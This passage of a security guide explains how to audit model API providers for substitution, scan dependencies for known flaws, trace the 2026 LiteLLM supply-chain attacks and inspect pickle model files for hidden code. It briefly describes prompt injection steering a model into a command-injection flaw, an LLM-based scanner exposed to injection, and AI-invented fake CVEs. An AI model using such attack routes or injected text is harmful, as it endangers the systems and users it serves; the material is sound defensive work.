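Suppose two reference answers match at 14 positions on average, two answers from the interface match at 16, and a reference answer and an interface answer match at 11. The difference is 14 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 8. If the same model produced both sets, the difference should be close to zero. To find out whether 8 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the shuffled sets almost never give a difference of 8 or more, the original sets probably come from different distributions.

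In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The endpoints have changed since then. A difference also did not prove dishonesty, because a provider could have quantized the model or misconfigured it.

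When Cai and colleagues later tried the test on smaller quantized models, its power stayed below 20% and was often close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider by chance. The test also did worse when a provider substituted another model for only some of the requests.

#### Resellers and fingerprints

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three resellers that offer access to well-known models without official approval. It used fingerprinting, which sends selected questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed this check. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. The researchers treat such a match as evidence that the reseller substituted another model, but not proof, and the results cover only these three resellers.

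In tests on six endpoints whose models were known, fingerprinting missed 5% of model substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution. The equality test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%, so a pass does not prove that an endpoint is running the advertised model.

An ordinary benchmark can also miss a substitution. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.61% and 42.93%, too close to tell apart easily. Their scores on competition mathematics differed more, at 14.44% and 3.33%.

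#### Allowing for differences between honest providers

Honest providers may run the same model with different temperatures (settings for how varied the answers are), discourage repetition to different degrees or add a system prompt. A test that ignores these differences can wrongly flag an honest provider, but allowing for all of them may cause the test to miss a real substitution. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish substitutions from these legitimate differences by looking at individual answers.

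Their test runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each token of an answer, using the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The test chooses the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, which shift all the answers together. A substitute model tends to leave a few answers that are still very surprising, so the test counts scores above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds what honest configurations normally produce. In the four main tests, that limit ranged from five to eight out of 200.

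With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit's requests cost less than $0.16. In the same comparison, adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, had no statistical power, though Mei and colleagues made the adaptations themselves.

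The test did worst when the substitute was the advertised model's previous release. In one setting with long answers, it caught the substitution no more than 7% of the time, even when the previous release answered a quarter of the requests. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. An alert is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it is running, but it does not prove fraud.

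For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in set situations rather than its wording. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. This is strong evidence that the method can detect a complete substitution, but it does not show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest provider or whether it would detect a substitute that answered one request in ten.

| Method | What the tester needs | Published result | Main limit |
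|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 answers from the interface and as many from a reference | 77.4% median power in simulations | Weak on small changes and partial substitution |
| Fingerprinting, as Zhang and colleagues used it | Answers to selected questions and a database of known models | Missed 5% of substitutions in a controlled test | A match is not proof |
| Surprise scores (Mei and colleagues) | 200 answers and the model's weights | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings | Cannot test a model with private weights |
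| Tool choices (*AgentProv*) | A trusted reference and a set of test situations | Separated all 630 pairs | Published rate covers only different models |

If the shop rented a model with private weights, it could use the developer's official interface as its reference, or answers it saved on the day of its injection test. A later difference would mean that its injection results may be out of date, but would not identify the new model. Regular checks produce some false alarms. If the false alarm rate is 5% per check, a year of independent monthly checks has about a 46% chance of at least one. The shop should therefore repeat a failed check before acting on it.

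Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the output tokens, which Cai and colleagues found to be stronger evidence of which model is running than the text alone. They also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can produce signed evidence of what they loaded. A customer could compare that evidence with a published hash, but only if the provider installed the hardware and offered the check.

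## Checking libraries for known flaws

Once the tester knows which libraries the bicycle shop uses, a scanner can compare them with public records of known flaws. The scan takes minutes, but interpreting the results takes longer, because a recorded flaw may do no harm in the shop's system, and a clean result may only mean that nobody has reported a problem yet.

The full check has five steps:

1. List every dependency, including transitive ones. The shop's developers might choose an agent framework that in turn installs LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many companies.
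2. Match each name and version to advisories, which are published notices of flaws.
3. Work out whether an attacker could reach the flawed code in this system.
4. Look for evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw.
5. Fix the flaw, or accept it and record why.

Testers use CVE and OSV records for the matching, and the other three sources in this table to decide what to fix first:

| Name | What it is | Main limit |
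|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | A public catalogue that gives each reported flaw a number | Some problems, including many malicious packages, never get a number |
| OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) | A database of advisories that lists affected versions in a form programs can read | Covers open-source packages, so commercial products need another source |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A severity score from 0 to 10 that combines the ease of an attack with the harm it could do | Does not measure how likely an attack is |
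| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | A daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days | Covers attacks anywhere, not attacks on one particular system |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | A list of flaws that attackers have exploited in practice | A flaw appears only after someone has detected an attack |

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains both CVSS and EPSS.

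### Matching versions to advisories

Version ranges can be more complicated than they look. An entry in OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online database of security threats, covers CVE-2026-145672. LiteLLM's developers fixed this flaw in four series of releases, so the highest version number is not always the safest:

| Installed version | Affected by CVE-2026-145672? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.103.9 | Yes | The fix for this series came in 1.103.10 |
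| 1.103.10 | No | It contains the fix |
| 1.105.3 | Yes | It is newer than 1.103.10, but its own series had no fix until 1.105.6 |
| 1.107.0 | No | It falls outside the range, but attackers put malware in this release |

A scanner can also get the first row wrong if it compares version numbers as plain text. It would sort 1.103.10 before 1.103.9, because the character "1" comes before "9", so it would treat the vulnerable version as newer than the fix and pass it.

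Matching packages by name also causes errors, because two unrelated packages can share a name if one is on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and the other is on npm, its JavaScript counterpart. OSV avoids this by recording the registry with the name. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) identifies software by vendor and product instead, so a scanner using it must work out which package each entry refers to.

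### Why scanners disagree

In 2021, Nasif Imtiaz, Seaver Thorn and Laurie Williams ran nine dependency scanners on one large web application and got widely different counts of vulnerable dependencies. Their manual checks suggested that the accuracy of each scanner's vulnerability database was a major reason for the differences.

Databases differ partly because they have different rules for what to include. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) records an attack on LiteLLM in March but has no CVE number, so a scanner that looked up only CVEs would not have found it. Scanners can also scan different things, such as the shop's lock file or its container image.

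A tester who runs two scanners can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose that, after the tester removes false alarms, scanner A has found 40 flaws, scanner B has found 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is:

30 / 0.6 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different flaws, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the scanners miss flaws independently. Scanners often share databases and therefore miss the same flaws, so the real number missing from both is probably higher.

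### What the flaws in LLM software look like

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that the code-hosting site GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for terms such as the names of models and agent frameworks, then reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand. Of these, 84 mainly ran or coordinated language models, 16 were supporting tools such as databases, and 33 had little to do with language models.

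Most of the flaws were ordinary coding mistakes. The most common type, with 24 cases, let an attacker insert code that the program would run. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding stored data in a way that can run hidden code) followed with 22 cases each. The researchers found no kind of coding mistake specific to language models, so the shop can use the same scanners as any other software company.

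About 65% of the flaws were critical or high in severity. About 20% had no fix when the researchers collected their data, so updating would not always have helped.

The researchers also used OWASP's 2025 list of risks to label a random sample of 100 advisories, all from the first two groups of packages. They labelled 44 as supply chain, 20 as excessive agency and 18 as prompt injection. Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. The supply chain figure depends on how the annotators read the category, because a flaw in any package can become a supply chain problem for whoever installs it.

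GitHub's advisories have no field to record that a language model is involved, so a tester has to read the description to find out. The study's keyword search could miss relevant advisories, and it covers only flaws that someone reported through GitHub.

LiteLLM, an LLM gateway, has had several serious flaws. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two that the security company Check Point found. The gateway's maker (LiteLLM, 2026) described a third in October. The company's announcement gives a GitHub identifier for this flaw but no CVE number.

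| Flaw | Affected versions of LiteLLM | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Before 1.83.9 | Anyone with an account could take over the gateway |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Before 1.83.9 | An attacker could obtain the company's keys for AI providers |
| GHSA-w4c7-34wj-hqm8 | Enterprise deployments without the fix in 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 or 1.106.5 | A stranger who could connect to the gateway could become its administrator |

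These flaws matter more in a gateway than in most libraries, because a gateway often stores the keys for every AI provider a company uses.

### Whether an attacker can reach the flawed code

A library can have a flaw that does not affect the system using it. Suppose the shop's PDF library checks digital signatures incorrectly, but the attachment reader only extracts text. An attacker may then have no way to run the flawed code. The tester has to find out whether the program loads the library, calls the flawed function and has the vulnerable setting turned on, and whether an outsider can supply the input that triggers the flaw.

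Some scanners automate part of this work with a call graph, a map of which functions call each other. If no path leads from the application to the flawed function, the scanner marks the flaw as unreachable. But a Python program can choose a function by name while it is running, and a call graph may miss that path. An "unreachable" label is therefore a good reason to fix something else first, but it doesn't prove that the shop is safe.

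Language models make this judgment harder because they can pass a stranger's text to code that strangers could not otherwise reach. Suppose the order tool has a command injection flaw in its order-number field. The supplier might rate the flaw as minor because only staff normally fill in that field. In the shop, however, the model fills it in after reading a stranger's ticket. Shifat and colleagues found similar combinations in real advisories. Prompt injection and excessive agency occurred together in 10 of the 100 advisories they studied.

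A version scan also can't detect insecure settings. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM deployments on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Updating the software would not necessarily fix these settings, so the tester has to check them separately.

### Evidence of exploitation and what to fix first

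CVE-2026-145672 has a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. An attacker who can connect to the server over a network could read, change or disable everything on it, without an account or help from a user. When the CVE appeared on 6 December, only one organisation had scored its severity. OffSeq had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and knew of no public attack code.

A lack of reported attacks means little on the day a flaw becomes public, so the shop should still update quickly if its gateway is open to the internet. It would be more reassuring if the flaw had been public for two years.

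CISA's catalogue provides stronger evidence, because every entry has a record of real attacks. In September, the agency added seven flaws, including some in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attackers are already targeting the software around AI models.

The tester can combine this evidence with reachability. In this invented example, the flaw with the highest CVSS score is not the most urgent:

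| Finding in the shop | CVSS | Can an outsider reach it? | Evidence of exploitation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF library | 7.8 | Yes, through attachments | On CISA's list | Update today |
| Image library with no fix yet | 8.1 | Yes, through customers' photos | EPSS of 40% | Stop accepting photos until a fix exists |
| Administration page of the serving software | 9.8 | No, the page is off and a test confirmed it | None | Update with the next planned release |
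| Tool on a developer's test machine | 6.5 | No route from a ticket | EPSS below 1% | Accept and review in three months |

The 40% is the estimated chance that someone somewhere will try to exploit the image flaw in the next 30 days. The chance that an attacker will target the shop could be much lower.

When the shop accepts a flaw, it should record the reason, the person responsible and the conditions. For example, the administration page is a low priority only while it stays off, so the shop has to reconsider if a developer turns it on. After an update, the tester should confirm that the live process has loaded the new version.

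### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

The flaws described so far were mistakes in a library's code. An attacker can also publish a malicious version of a genuine library, which happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026.

On 24 March, LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI with malware that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that the company used in its builds. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believed they used stolen credentials to get into its publishing process. They then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, outside the official release process. OSV gives the same origin but cites LiteLLM's notice, so its account may not be independent.

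A tool for finding vulnerable software had therefore helped attackers distribute malware. The shop's own scanner is also a dependency, so it should run with read access to the files it checks but without the passwords the shop uses to publish software or log in to its servers.

OSV published its record at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first malicious package appeared. Suppose the shop had installed version 1.82.7 at 10:45. Scans at different times would have returned these results:

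| Time of the scan | Version in use | Result | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:00 UTC | 1.82.6 | No warning about this attack | The malicious releases have not appeared |
| 24 March, 11:00 UTC | 1.82.7 | No warning about this attack | The shop is running malware |
| 24 March, 16:30 UTC | 1.82.7 | A warning, if the scanner uses OSV and has fetched the new record | The malware has had almost six hours to steal keys |
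| 1 April | 1.83.0 | No warning about this attack | The shop has a clean version, but the stolen keys may still work |

The second and fourth results are both misleading. The second scan ran before anyone had published an advisory. The fourth, in April, checked only the current version, so the tester also needs to search build logs for every version the shop has installed. LiteLLM told affected users to replace all passwords and keys on the machine, because removing the package does not recover stolen ones.

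Accounts differ on how long the packages were available, even within LiteLLM's notice. According to the notice, they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. But LiteLLM also asks anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and the notice includes user-contributed scripts that search build logs from 08:00 to 12:44.

The longer period may be a precaution. A company's own cache can keep supplying a package after PyPI blocks it, so a copy installed at 15:00 could still be malicious, and a search that stopped at 12:44 would miss it. The tester should search the widest period and look for the version numbers. If the 40-minute figure is right, the packages were gone from PyPI almost five hours before OSV published its record, so no scan based on that record could have stopped anyone from installing them from PyPI.

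Comparing the packages on PyPI with the source code in LiteLLM's public repository might have caught the attack sooner, because the attackers changed the packages but not the repository code. LiteLLM later used this comparison to check its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean.

### The second attack, in October

On 21 October, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, through its official release process. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company had accidentally published a master key in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but did not revoke it, and attackers used it on 10 October to reach the company's internal systems.

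This time the malware also reached the ready-made Docker images that many companies use to run LiteLLM. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the affected labels included "latest" and "main-stable", so a company could have received the malware without asking for version 1.107.0.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
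| How the attackers published them | Directly to PyPI | Through the official release process |
| Where the attack began | Trivy, according to LiteLLM | A key that the company had not revoked |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

A company that moved to the official Docker image after March because it had been safe then could still have been affected in October. Checking signatures would not have helped either, because the official process had signed the malicious release.

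*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated build systems can download the same package many times, so this figure is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying out stolen cloud credentials. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

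Martin also cites Microsoft's finding that the malware could run even if a program never used LiteLLM. Reachability analysis therefore does not help with a malicious package. The shop has to treat the whole machine as compromised as soon as it finds the package there.

### Pinning versions

Developers can pin a dependency by telling the packaging tool to install one exact version. The shop's system then does not install a new release until someone changes the pin. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's Docker image because its dependencies were pinned, but users who requested the newest version could receive the malware.

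However, a pin also keeps old flaws in place. After both attacks, users received advice to pin versions that turned out to have serious flaws:

| Advice | Malicious releases it blocked | Flaws it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| March: pin 1.82.6 or earlier | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.9 |
| October: pin 1.106.2 | 1.107.0 | CVE-2026-145672 and, for enterprise users, GHSA-w4c7-34wj-hqm8, both fixed in 1.106.5 |

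The March advice came from LiteLLM, which also said users could move to a later version once it had verified one. The October advice came from the security company SlowMist, according to EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026). That advice was out of date within days, because LiteLLM released 1.106.5 to the public on 27 October.

Both pieces of advice were reasonable when given, since a known flaw is usually less urgent than active malware, but leaving the pin in place after the emergency would be a mistake. A pin should have an owner and a review date, like any other accepted risk. For a container image, the shop should pin the digest rather than a label such as "latest", because an attacker who has taken over the developers' account could move the label to another image.

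The shop could also wait a day before installing any new release. That would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, since PyPI or the developers removed every copy within three hours. Waiting would not help against malware that takes weeks to discover, and it would leave the shop exposed for an extra day when a release fixes a serious flaw.

That extra day may be more dangerous than it used to be. LiteLLM says that anyone can ask an AI model to compare a new open-source release with the previous one and identify the flaws it fixes. The company now assumes that attacks begin when a fix comes out, rather than when an advisory does. The shop could reasonably delay routine updates by a few days and have someone review security fixes immediately. That person should confirm the fix through a second channel, because attackers could label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

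On 6 October, LiteLLM finished the fix for GHSA-w4c7-34wj-hqm8, which affected only enterprise users, and released it to them privately so that they could install it before the flaw became public. It published the fix and an advisory three weeks later, a week later than planned, because it struggled to make sure that every customer knew about the fix and had installed it. Until then, scanners that relied on public databases could not detect the flaw.

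LiteLLM plans to make this arrangement permanent for its most severe flaws and is considering how to include users of the free version. If a future flaw affects everyone and the private fixes go only to paying customers, other users will have to wait for protection. They might still benefit if secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the flaw.

Working faster can also weaken a company's controls. In the week of the October attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules for approving releases to publish fixes more often, and the attackers used the easier process. Wang points out that the attackers had enough access to remove the stricter rules anyway, so the attack might well have succeeded without the change.

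### More reported flaws in 2026

The number of reported flaws rose much faster in 2026 than forecasters expected. FIRST had predicted 66,000 CVEs for the year, but the count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. By 18 November, the count had passed 100,000, or about 310 a day, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

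Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. For example, Wiz's researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's code and found several problems, including CVE-2026-59822, which let an attacker get past a login check.

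Not every new CVE is a real flaw. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. They still reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score. A scanner that relies on the database would report such an entry as urgent. Before the shop replaces a library, the tester should check that its maintainers have confirmed the flaw or that someone has reproduced it.

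The growth is a particular problem for the NVD, which NIST runs. Its staff take CVE records and add information that scanners need, such as severity scores and affected products. They had already fallen behind in 2024, leaving thousands of records without these additions. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST asked for public advice on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research.

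Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws. They proposed four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system, which suggests they do not think faster processing would be enough. Together with the fake entries, NIST's request and their reply are good reason not to rely on the NVD alone, although neither document measures the current backlog.

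A flaw's CVE record can appear well after a fix is available. LiteLLM's public releases of 27 October fixed CVE-2026-145672, but the CVE record did not appear until 6 December, 40 days later. The shop should therefore follow its main suppliers' release notes and security mailing lists as well as the databases. It should also rescan its list of libraries every day, even if the software has not changed, because new advisories can report flaws in libraries that passed the previous scan. Each scan report should state which databases the scanner used and when it last updated them.

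## Inspecting model files before they are loaded

A scan for known flaws can pass every library in the bicycle shop's system and still miss a malicious model file, because a file a stranger uploaded yesterday has no CVE number. Code in such a file may attack the computer that opens it, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. The tester therefore inspects each downloaded file before the shop's server loads it.

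### Why opening a model file can run code

In memory, a model is a set of connected Python objects, such as layers and settings, and the numbers they hold. Python's pickle format saves these objects as instructions for rebuilding them, which the loading program carries out in order. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import Python functions and call them. A legitimate file uses them to recreate a layer, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the computer.

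This code can run as soon as the shop loads the model, before anyone types a prompt, and it has the same permissions as the program that loaded it. On the shop's server, it might be able to read the keys for the order and email tools.

Pickle is still common on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 44.9% of the popular repositories they examined in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found it in 9.3%. The studies identified pickle files in different ways, but newer models seem to use the format less, although the older ones are still available to download.

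### Formats that hold only weights

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a model's numbers and has no instruction for calling a function. Loading a safetensors file is therefore much safer than loading a pickle file. The shop should prefer it, but other parts of the download can still cause harm:

- Custom loading code: The weights are useless without a program that describes the model's structure, and some repositories supply their own. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that sharing only weights shifts the trust to this outside code. The tester should read it or choose a model that the standard libraries support.
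- Templates and tokenizers: Tampering with the conversation template, or with the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, can change what the model reads. The tester should compare both with the original developer's copies.
- Converters: A program that turns a pickle file into safetensors usually has to open the pickle file first. In an early demonstration, which *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes, the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious model to impersonate Hugging Face's conversion bot. An attacker could have used the bot's identity to replace other people's models.
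- Parsers: The software that reads a safetensors file can have flaws of its own, just like the library that reads the shop's PDFs.

Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. The tester should check which of the two files the shop's server opens and delete the other.

### Inspecting a file step by step

Suppose the shop wants to replace its assistant's model with a newer one from the hub. The inspection has six steps:

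1. Identify the format. The file's name is not enough, because a name ending in ".bin" can belong to several formats. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a tool called ModelShield that reads the start of the file to find out. It also flags files that match more than one format or contain an ordinary program. The tester should compare the file's size with its description, too. One malicious upload claimed to be a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB.
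2. Check the origin and hash. The tester confirms who uploaded the file and compares its hash with the one the developer published, as described earlier.
3. Scan the file without loading it. A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file but does not carry them out. The tester records the scanner's version and whether the scan finished.
4. Open the file in an isolated environment. This is a disposable machine with invented passwords and no route to the shop's network. It should have the same libraries as the real server, because some files do nothing if a library is missing. The tester also gives the model a few inputs, since loading it may not be enough. Of 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 19 acted only when the model ran.
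5. Record network and file activity. A model normally reads its own files and some libraries. It has no reason to read saved passwords or start a command shell.
6. Convert or reject. If the file passes, the tester converts it to safetensors on the isolated machine and checks that the new file gives the same answers. The shop then records the new file's hash and loads only that file.

NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions an organisation has tested and approved. Without one, a developer at the shop could later download a newer version of the same model and skip the inspection.

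According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. Since October 2025, its file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service for checking suspicious files. A missing result does not mean that a file passed, because the scan may be pending or may have failed. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid result, about 7% of those in their sample.

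The activity log from step 5 can be hard to interpret, because loading a model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system. Ali and Case report that an earlier study looked for individual suspicious requests, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. Their tool looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Digregorio and colleagues instead list the actions that a normal model takes while loading or running, and flag anything else. The shop's tester can do a simple version of this by loading a trusted model of the same type and comparing the two logs.

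Running a file in isolation shows only what it did on that machine during that run. ModelShield missed four malicious files in one test because they were written for Windows and the test machine ran Linux. It missed five others because the machine lacked packages they needed, and detected all five once the researchers installed the packages.

### CVE-2025-32434 and the limits of a safe mode

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a "weights-only" mode for opening pickle files more safely. The mode lets a file call only functions on a short list. PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe, according to DKCERT's security advisory *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), and many developers relied on it.

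Ji'an Zhou then found that a malicious file could run commands even with the weights-only mode turned on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. That version was also the first to use the mode by default, so the flaw mattered most to careful developers who had turned it on themselves in an older version.

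A second flaw in the same mode followed in January 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) says the flaw affects versions before 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists a version 2.6.0 package as vulnerable, so a developer who had updated just far enough to fix the first flaw could still have the second.

Keras, another library for building models, had a similar problem. Digregorio and colleagues describe CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let a file in Keras's supposedly safe format run code even in safe mode. After the flaw became public, Hugging Face added detection rules from the security company Protect AI, but other scanners on its hub still missed it weeks later.

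The shop should still use these modes, because they block many malicious files with little effort. It should also keep the library up to date and open each new file in isolation first. During the inspection, the tester should check that the mode is on in the running program, because Kellas and colleagues found that some libraries turn it off so their models will load.

### Forbidden and permitted operations

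Many static scanners use a list of forbidden operations, such as functions that run commands. They miss any harmful function not on the list, and Python and its libraries contain too many functions for the list to be complete. They can also raise false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function legitimately.

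A list of permitted operations blocks everything else, including harmful functions that nobody has thought of. However, it also blocks harmless models that need an unusual function. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's weights-only mode blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. The list can also fail if a permitted function turns out to be dangerous or, as with CVE-2025-32434, if the software that enforces the list has a flaw.

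NCSC-NZ says that weights-only formats and safe loading modes rarely have significant downsides. That may be true for the shop, which can choose from many safetensors models, but less so for people who depend on a particular pickle file. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that the weights-only mode could not load.

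PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues developed, reduces this problem by making a separate list for each library. It analyses each library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need. It also blocked all 84 malicious files, and it blocked fewer harmless files, 51 in total.

### How well the scanners work

Ali and Case tested several more tools on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues built a larger set, with 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. The table gives the share of malicious files that each tool detected or blocked, followed by the share of harmless files for which it raised a false alarm:

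| Tool | How it works | Kellas set: detected / false alarms | Qin set: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 89% / 6% | 92% / 5% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted lists | 94% / 6% | 100% / 29% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 2% / 100% | 99% / 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Static rules | 98% / 36% | Not tested |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Permitted list | 100% / 38% | Not tested |
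| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 100% / 20% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Isolated run | 56% / 0% | Not tested |
| DITTO | Static trace that a language model interprets | Not tested | 100% / 0.7% |

The same tool can get very different results in different tests. Fickling detected only 2% of the malicious files in Ali and Case's test because it could not read many of them. When Digregorio and colleagues ran a different version on almost the same files, it detected every malicious file but had a false-alarm rate of 38%. PickleScan raised more false alarms on the Qin set, which deliberately included harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe or had not scanned.

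When calculating each scanner's rates, Qin and colleagues also left out the files it could not process. ModelScan completed only 79.3% of its scans, so its 92% rate does not mean it would catch 92% of all malicious files. The shop should treat an unfinished scan as a failed one.

Definitions of "malicious" also differ. ModelShield's 56% looks poor partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran, and most of those only displayed a message. Digregorio and colleagues reclassified 21 such files as harmless, after which their own tool missed nothing, compared with 26% under the original definition. A file that displays an unexpected message has still run code that a model does not need, so the shop would be wise to reject it.

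DITTO has the best results in the table, but they depend on the language model that interprets the trace. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, whereas it made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Such scanners are also exposed to prompt injection because they read untrusted material. DITTO caught the one injected file that the researchers describe, but a single case is too little evidence to rely on.

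PickleBall, ModelShield and DITTO were each tested by their own developers. NCSC-NZ warns that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify and advises users to assess them before relying on them.

### What scans of public hubs have found

Test sets contain far more malicious files than a real hub does. Scans of public repositories give a better idea of how often a flag is right:

| Scan | Examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
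|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 145,000 models on three hubs | Not stated separately | 41 |
| Ali and Case, continued scan to August 2026 | 224,164 models on Hugging Face | Not stated separately | 105 |
| Ali and Case, four static scanners together | 10,000 models | 565 | 8 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, isolated loading | 77,974 model files | 23 | 23 |
| Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face's own results | 8,859 pickle files | 21 "unsafe" | 0 |

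Only 8 of the 565 models that the static scanners flagged, about 1.4%, were malicious. Malicious models are so rare that false alarms outnumber them, as in the earlier example of backdoor scanners. Hugging Face's results also included 2,998 files marked "caution", which would take a long time to check by hand.

All 23 flags from isolated loading were correct, but that does not show how many malicious files the method missed. Digregorio and colleagues did not run the models after loading them, and they left out nearly 11,000 files that needed extra software. In Ali and Case's sample of 10,000, ModelShield found only five of the eight malicious models. If it missed the same share in the full scan, there would be about 66 malicious models instead of the 41 it found, although eight models are too few for a reliable estimate.

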